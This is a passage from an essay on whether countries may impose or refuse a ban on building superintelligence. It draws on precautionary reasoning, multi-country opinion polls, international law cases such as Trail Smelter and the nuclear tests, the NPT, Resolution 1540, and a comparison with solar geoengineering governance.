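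A builder could use nearly the same words to argue that, if there is a threat of an engineered pandemic, a lack of certainty about it is no reason to postpone building a superintelligence that might stop it. Aaronson reasons this way when he argues for accepting a 2 per cent risk, since he treats life without advanced AI as dangerous too. A ban could also do irreversible damage, and not only to patients who died waiting. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

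The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Most decisions carry risks on every side, so a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. People overlook this, he argued, because they notice some dangers more readily than others. A campaigner may vividly picture a rogue superintelligence and hardly think about the patients, while someone with a dying child may do the reverse.

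Supporters of a ban can reply that precaution should mean avoiding the worst possible outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a rule of this kind in 2006, but only for cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, face outcomes they could not accept, and care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The first two conditions fit superintelligence fairly well. The third fits a healthy person in Norway much better than a patient with six months to live, so peoples could disagree about whether the rule applied.

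The worst possible outcome of a ban could also be extinction, for example if bombing a data centre started a nuclear war, or if a pandemic arrived that only a superintelligence could have stopped. Most people would say that this is much less likely than extinction from building a superintelligence. They may well be right, but they are comparing probabilities again, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

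### What people in different countries want

The public can't say how likely extinction is, but it has as much authority as anyone on which risks are worth taking. Most multi-country surveys cover AI in general. In October 2026, American voters were asked more directly about superintelligence, and over half said they opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

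Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* (2026) reports on a Politico poll in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Depending on the country, 45 to 51 per cent of respondents thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted more powerful models for their potential benefits to humanity. Between 55 and 65 per cent rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate, substantial or almost inevitable.

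These results suggest that supporters and opponents are divided within countries as much as between them. A government would override about a third of its own people by joining a ban and close to half by building superintelligence. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in the same month that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Many people evidently fear extinction without wanting all development to end.

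Surveys that include more of the world give different results, partly because of how the questions are worded. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), interviewers asked 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 whether they were more excited or more concerned about the increasing use of AI in daily life. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, excitement was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries surveyed and did not exceed 30 per cent in any of them.

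Gallup got a much more positive result in September 2026, when more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that worry was high in Western countries. That same month, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found pessimism about jobs and inequality. The two surveys' findings are compatible, because people can like the AI they use and still expect to lose their jobs to it.

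Other surveys show the same mixture. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam, ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos surveys in 30 countries, shows that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many of them between 2022 and 2025, including by 12 percentage points in Germany and 9 in China.

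None of this shows whether Nigerians or Indians want anyone to build a superintelligence. Someone who likes a translation app may never have thought about superintelligence. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review that mainly covers North America and Europe, warns against applying its findings to other regions. If worry is concentrated in the West, a ban that Western voters demanded could override more hopeful peoples elsewhere. To know whether this is so, we would need a survey that asked them about superintelligence directly.

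Such a survey should also ask who may decide. One question in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". The answers measure how much of their own country's independence people would give up. It would be just as useful to know how many think their country may override a people that considers the danger small, or let others override it.

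## How objecting states have been treated in law and practice

No rule of international law mentions superintelligence, so a government that objects to another country's project would have to argue from general rules, as would the country building it. Those rules come mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, the practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A state that feared superintelligence would cite the builder's duty not to harm other states, and one that wanted to build it would cite its right to stay out of a ban.

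### The duty not to harm other states

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States let a tribunal settle the dispute, and in 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada had to pay damages and limit the smelter's emissions, but the smelter kept running.

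The International Court of Justice traces the no-harm rule back to this award. The rule requires states to take due care that activities under their control do not cause significant harm abroad. The tribunal's demand for proof of injury would defeat most complaints about superintelligence, because a people that fears extinction can point only to a risk, not to existing damage like that to the American farmers' crops.

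The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles by the UN's expert body on international law, covers activities with either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. A superintelligence project could therefore fall under the articles even if a catastrophe were unlikely. Whether a risk exists depends on what a properly informed observer would have known, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying it sincerely underestimated the danger.

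The harm has to follow physically from the activity. The Commission left out harm caused by economic and social policies, so a country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI could not complain under the articles. Like Nozick, it separated dangers that depend on a further human decision from those that don't. The articles cover an accidental explosion in a weapons stockpile, but not a war fought with the weapons. They would therefore apply more readily if the builder lost control of a superintelligence than if it used one for conquest, although a lawyer for the builder might argue that software has no physical consequences of its own.

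Under the articles, the state hosting the project has to consult the states likely to be harmed by it and look for a fair balance of interests. The factors include the project's benefits to the host, the harm it might do to others, and whether the host could get similar results more safely. Another factor is how strictly the objecting state regulates the same activity at home, so a country that objected to American AI while running a reckless programme of its own would have a weaker case.

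If the talks fail, the project may go ahead. The International Law Commission gave the affected states no veto, because a state could otherwise block a neighbour's project by negotiating in bad faith. The host must still take the objectors' interests into account, and the objectors keep their other legal rights. This protection is close to the right to negotiate that Young proposed, and far weaker than a patient's right to refuse an operation. The rule is sensible for a dam or a chemical plant, where the victims of an accident can demand compensation afterwards, but it offers little to people who fear that nobody would survive the accident. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, and the Commission's record, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no such treaty.

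In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the no-harm rule to the global climate, which all states affect together. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm across a border, as in the Trail Smelter case. The Court held that states must take all the care they reasonably can, but do not break the rule merely because harm occurs. The required care rises with the probability and severity of the harm, and with a state's capabilities. States may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so even a state that has suffered no special injury can complain.

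Much of this reasoning would help a state that objected to superintelligence, because the danger is global, the possible harm is as severe as any could be, and the likely builders are the states most capable of taking care. But the Court could rely on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel, and it called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", which nobody can yet say about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The Court was also interpreting duties to protect the environment, and its opinion is not binding, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* points out.

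### French nuclear tests in the Pacific

In 1973, Australia and New Zealand went to the International Court of Justice to stop France's nuclear tests in the Pacific. France had exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the previous seven years (International Court of Justice, 1974). The main site, Mururoa atoll, is about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland, but Australia said that fallout had reached its territory. France replied that the amount was negligible. Australia asked the Court to declare further tests unlawful and order France to stop, and New Zealand brought a similar case. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and sent nobody to the hearings.

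On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice told France to avoid nuclear tests that would deposit fallout on Australian territory while the case continued, and it made a similar order for New Zealand. France carried out two more series of tests, in mid-1973 and mid-1974. Australia reported fresh fallout and called France's conduct a deliberate breach of the order.

French officials then announced that the 1974 series of nuclear tests would be France's last in the atmosphere. In December the Court decided by nine votes to six that these public statements bound France and that Australia's claim "no longer had any object", according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). The Court never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and two other judges rejected the finding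 that nothing remained to decide, because Australia had asked for a declaration about the law as well as an end to the tests.

The objectors got much of what they wanted, but how much the lawsuit contributed is unclear. France had just developed the ability to test underground, so it could stop atmospheric tests and keep its weapons programme. When it resumed underground testing in 1995 after a three-year pause, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. A developer might similarly give up superintelligence if narrower AI offered most of the benefits, but a court order alone would probably not stop a powerful government that had no such alternative.

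Such an order might also be impossible to get, because the Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance in January 1974. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, and China has no general acceptance in force. To sue the United States or China over superintelligence, a state would need to find a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction.

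Australia had not always objected to atmospheric tests. According to Bishop's digest of the case, it had approved of and taken part in earlier British and American ones. Britain held some of those tests at Maralinga in South Australia, on the land of Aboriginal people whom the authorities had moved away. The Polynesians living nearest to Mururoa had more reason to complain than most Australians, but only states can bring cases to the Court, and their state, France, was the one conducting the tests.

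### Treaties and the states that stay out

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but Australia could not enforce it against France, which had never joined. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states the general rule that a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. A treaty banning superintelligence would therefore bind only its members, even if 190 countries joined and one did not.

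A treaty's rules can later become custom, and custom normally binds every state. But a state that objects clearly and consistently while a custom is forming, known as a persistent objector, can usually escape it. In 1951, in a dispute with Norway over fishing grounds, Britain argued that a country could claim a bay as its own waters only if the mouth was no more than ten miles wide. The International Court of Justice doubted that this was a general rule, and said it would not apply to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

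Governments sometimes object with this doctrine in mind. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 that they would never join it and would reject any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. Washington's September 2026 statements against global AI governance could serve the same purpose if a custom against building superintelligence began to form.

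A state that refuses a treaty is still bound by the customary international law that already applied to it. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the Court rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their duties. The Court held that states do not have to conclude treaties but must make a good-faith effort to act together. A state that stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way must prove that its policies meet its duties under customary law.

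By analogy, a country that refused to join a superintelligence treaty would not have to accept the treaty's limits on chips or training runs. Other countries could still ask it to show that its own precautions were adequate. This would put some of the burden of proof on the country building superintelligence without treating it as having agreed to the treaty.

### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

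The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, sets different rules for two groups of states. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had all tested a nuclear device before 1967 and could keep their weapons while negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any. India considered this discriminatory and refused to join.

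India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in May 1998. That autumn, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the great powers, which insisted that nuclear weapons kept them safe, had no good reason to deny that the same weapons could keep India safe. His argument for equality between states left out the people of Pakistan, whose government responded with its own tests about two weeks after India's.

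India's nuclear tests did not break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India had never joined it. The UN Security Council condemned India's and Pakistan's tests in June 1998 and urged both countries to join, but did not order them to. Other states pressured India by withholding trade and aid. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules later cut India off from most civilian nuclear trade. The United States added sanctions in 1998. India kept its weapons despite this pressure, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their main restriction after the United States lobbied for it.

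The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website cites India, Pakistan and Israel as countries that acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To prevent a similar exception for superintelligence, Article I requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from building it.

On paper this is compatible with the Vienna Convention, because only the members take on duties, but its purpose is to make outsiders follow a rule they have refused. Withholding AI chips from them, as the draft also proposes, would resemble what the nuclear suppliers did to India, and would be lawful unless it broke a trade agreement or another promise. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another for an attack, but that would not make it lawful to bomb an outsider's data centre, because members cannot waive the rights of a non-member.

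The comparison with nuclear weapons also weakens the case for a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is usually considered a success, even though four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons, because far more countries could have built them. A ban on an uncontrollable superintelligence could fail completely if a single country refused to join and built one, as India did with nuclear weapons.

### Rules that bind objectors

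States cannot opt out of a few basic norms, which lawyers call peremptory, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. South Africa defended apartheid for decades, but that did not exempt it from the ban on racial discrimination. A norm becomes peremptory when the community of states as a whole accepts that no exceptions are allowed. In its 2022 conclusions, the International Law Commission explained that this requires a very large and representative majority, not unanimity.

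A ban on superintelligence might one day become a peremptory norm, but governments are far from accepting it as one when they cannot agree on whether the UN should supervise AI. Existing peremptory norms would be more useful to countries resisting a ban. One is the prohibition of aggression, so a coalition that attacked a foreign data centre would have to show that it was acting lawfully. The International Law Commission's list of these norms also includes self-determination, though both supporters and opponents of a ban can appeal to it.

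The Security Council can also bind a state against its will. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and this duty takes priority over duties under other treaties. An objecting state has therefore consented to the procedure, though not to the particular decision.

In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium for weapons, confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. That April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control the materials and exports involved. Most of the Council's earlier orders had dealt with a particular conflict or country. Resolution 1540 set general rules for all states with no end date, much as a treaty would, but only the Council's 15 members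 could vote on it.

India objected that the Council was acting as a legislature, and said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Pakistan, then a Council member, argued that a body in which five nuclear powers held vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation, but still voted for the resolution. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), by the lawyer Stefan Talmon, defended the Council's power to make general rules, provided they were a necessary and proportionate response to a threat to peace.

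The resolution's sponsors made some effort to win over doubtful states. They negotiated for months, held an open debate in which states without a seat could speak, and included an assurance that the resolution would not change anyone's rights under existing weapons treaties. In 2005, India passed a law that carried out most of what the resolution required. A state may comply more readily if it has had a hearing, though India also had its own reasons to keep such weapons away from terrorists.

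Resolution 1540 is a useful model for superintelligence because it makes governments control private actors, and private companies lead the development of AI. The Security Council could similarly require every government to license large training runs. But Resolution 1540 required the permanent members to give up very little, while a limit on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up a great deal, and either could veto it. If both supported it, the Council could bind the rest of the world to a decision on which most countries had no vote.

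### Whether the law should require consent

The American legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in *Against Consent* (2012) that international law gives too much weight to states' refusals. If each state can reject any rule that leaves it worse off, governments can solve a shared problem only when every country they need gains from the solution. The winners could in theory pay the losers to agree, but states struggle to arrange such payments, and a state that expects to be paid has reason to exaggerate its losses. Negotiators often weaken the rule until nobody objects. Guzman wanted to keep consent but rely more on international organisations and other ways of making rules without unanimous agreement.

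Guzman's argument is most persuasive where one refusal can ruin everyone else's efforts. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives the example of smallpox eradication. If the disease had survived in a single country, it could have spread to the others again. A ban on superintelligence has the same weakness. Supporters of building superintelligence see it as more like deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everybody. Guzman's argument would support them less if the project itself risked destroying the Earth.

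In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Nico Krisch examined whether the need for global public goods, such as a stable climate, had led international law to rely less on the consent of states. He found that formal lawmaking had changed less than critics of consent might hope, and that powerful states had often bypassed it by acting alone or through informal groups. This may be the worst arrangement for a weak state, which loses the protection of a formal right to refuse without gaining a vote. A private understanding between Washington and Beijing about superintelligence could put everyone else in this position.

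The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, allows its members to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority. The new schedule also binds the minority, because all members accepted this procedure when they joined. The Protocol also restricted trade with non-member countries, but members could exempt a country that showed it was meeting the same limits. A superintelligence treaty could include a similar exemption, so that a country that objected to the treaty but built nothing dangerous could still buy chips.

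Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Getting them all to join was easier than it would be for a ban on superintelligence, because manufacturers had found substitutes for most of the banned chemicals, and richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones switch.

### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

Some lawyers think that no new agreement is needed to establish a duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

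1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
2. Enough experts fear extinction from AI for the principle to apply.
3. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to refrain from killing them.
4. States must therefore regulate AI developers, including private companies, even though nobody has proved that extinction is likely.

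If this is right, a government could not avoid the duty by refusing to sign a treaty. Druzin and colleagues consider the right to life part of customary law, which matters because China has not ratified the covenant that protects it. They also cite rulings that a state can be responsible for harm that originates on its territory and affects people abroad.

The first step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. The International Court of Justice has since made precaution part of the duty to prevent environmental harm, which strengthens their case but does not extend the principle to AI. They also want to require developers to prove that their products are safe, though they concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient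 international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way.

The third step has better support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, has said that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died. But its decisions have been more cautious than its general statements. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Committee considered the danger from rising seas over the next 10 to 15 years. In 2022 it found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and homes, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could also argue that there is still time to protect people from superintelligence, though this would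 be less convincing if the technology were only a few years away.

Druzin and colleagues also argue that no goal could justify AI research if humanity lost control and died out as a result. Nearly everyone would agree, but this judges the research by its worst outcome, whereas governments have to decide whether a benefit can justify some probability of that outcome. The right to life does not set an acceptable probability, and it may not even favour caution. The Human Rights Committee lists life-threatening diseases among the dangers that states should address, so a government could cite the same right as a reason to build a superintelligence that might cure them.

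Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, not to ban. States can choose their own methods, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the rules should take. In the cases they cite, courts have asked for measures such as licensing, supervision and penalties for those at fault. A government that licensed superintelligence projects and inspected them carefully could claim to have met this duty, even if other peoples still thought the risk far too high. The argument is therefore most useful against a government that does nothing.

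### Solar geoengineering

The closest current parallel is the dispute over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles in the upper atmosphere. Anyone who deployed it would change the climate of countries that objected. A ban would deny the cooling to countries that wanted relief from extreme heat.

In a 2015 paper, Martin Weitzman described solar geoengineering as a "free driver" problem. It may be so cheap that one country could do it alone, and the country that wants the most cooling would then set the temperature for everyone. This is the opposite of the free rider problem that economists usually worry about, in which nobody pays for a global benefit because everyone hopes others will.

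Imagine ten countries of equal size. Three want no cooling, five want half a degree and two want a full degree. If anyone may act alone, the planet cools by a full degree and eight countries get more than they wanted. Weitzman proposed a vote in which more cooling needs a supermajority. In a simple version of his model, let *a* be the harm to a country from each degree too much and *b* the harm from each degree too little. The share of votes that minimises the total harm is then

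*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If too much cooling is twice as bad as too little, the required share is 67 per cent. Seven of the ten countries want at least half a degree of cooling, so the half-degree proposal passes. If too much is three times as bad, the required share is 75 per cent and there is no spraying.

The same formula can apply to a yes-or-no decision about superintelligence, where *a* is the harm to a people that must live with a superintelligence it opposed and *b* is the loss to a people that must go without one it wanted. If *a* were 99 times *b*, building would need 99 per cent of the votes, and just over 1 per cent of voters could impose a ban on everyone else. That may be the right result if the figures are right. But a healthy population and a sick one would disagree about the figures, so they would have to settle much of the original dispute before they could agree on the voting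 rule.

Real negotiations have not come close to such a vote. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention adopted a non-binding decision against geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small experiments. The United States is not a member. In February 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, to gather expert information on solar geoengineering. African governments, supported by Pacific and Latin American countries including Vanuatu and Colombia, wanted the text to point towards an agreement not to use the technology. The United States and others opposed this, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. An earlier Swiss attempt had failed in 2019.

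African environment ministers called in 2023 for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering, and they renewed their opposition in 2025. One of their concerns is that nobody knows how it would change rainfall in Africa. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for research that included small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million to develop the technology. No agreement forbids solar geoengineering, so countries and companies can proceed without persuading anyone. The International Court of Justice advised in its climate opinion that states should use risky technologies with "prudence and caution", but that leaves a lot of discretion.

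In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and found more support for solar geoengineering in the global South than in the North. Respondents in the South tended to be younger and to feel more threatened by climate change. They also worried more that solar geoengineering would distribute risks unfairly between rich and poor countries.

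Most respondents knew little about the technology, so their support may not be firm. The governments and their publics may also have been answering different questions. A Kenyan can want a cooler climate and still not want a foreign power to control it. If African governments one day supported a ban on superintelligence, their peoples might not. Similarly, a poll showing enthusiasm for AI cures would not show that people were willing to let an American company decide.

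Some differences between the two technologies make superintelligence the harder case:

| | Solar geoengineering | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act alone | Many countries, for perhaps a few billion dollars a year | A few countries and companies with enough advanced chips |
| Whether others would notice | Yes, satellites can detect the particles | Perhaps not until training had finished |
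| Whether the actor could stop | Yes, the particles fall out within a year or two | Perhaps not, if it lost control |
| Other ways to get the benefit | Cutting emissions, though more slowly | Narrower AI, for some of the benefits |

Superintelligence has few possible builders, which should make a ban on it easier to negotiate than a ban on spraying, but also means that the states with the most to give up are the hardest to coerce. The difference in how easily each can be stopped matters most to objectors. A country whose rains failed after someone else's spraying could demand an end to it, and if the spraying stopped, the climate would begin to return to its earlier state. Stopping suddenly after many years would be dangerous, because the warming masked by the particles would return quickly, but governments could reduce the spraying gradually. The objectors would still be there to negotiate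 the timetable and claim compensation.
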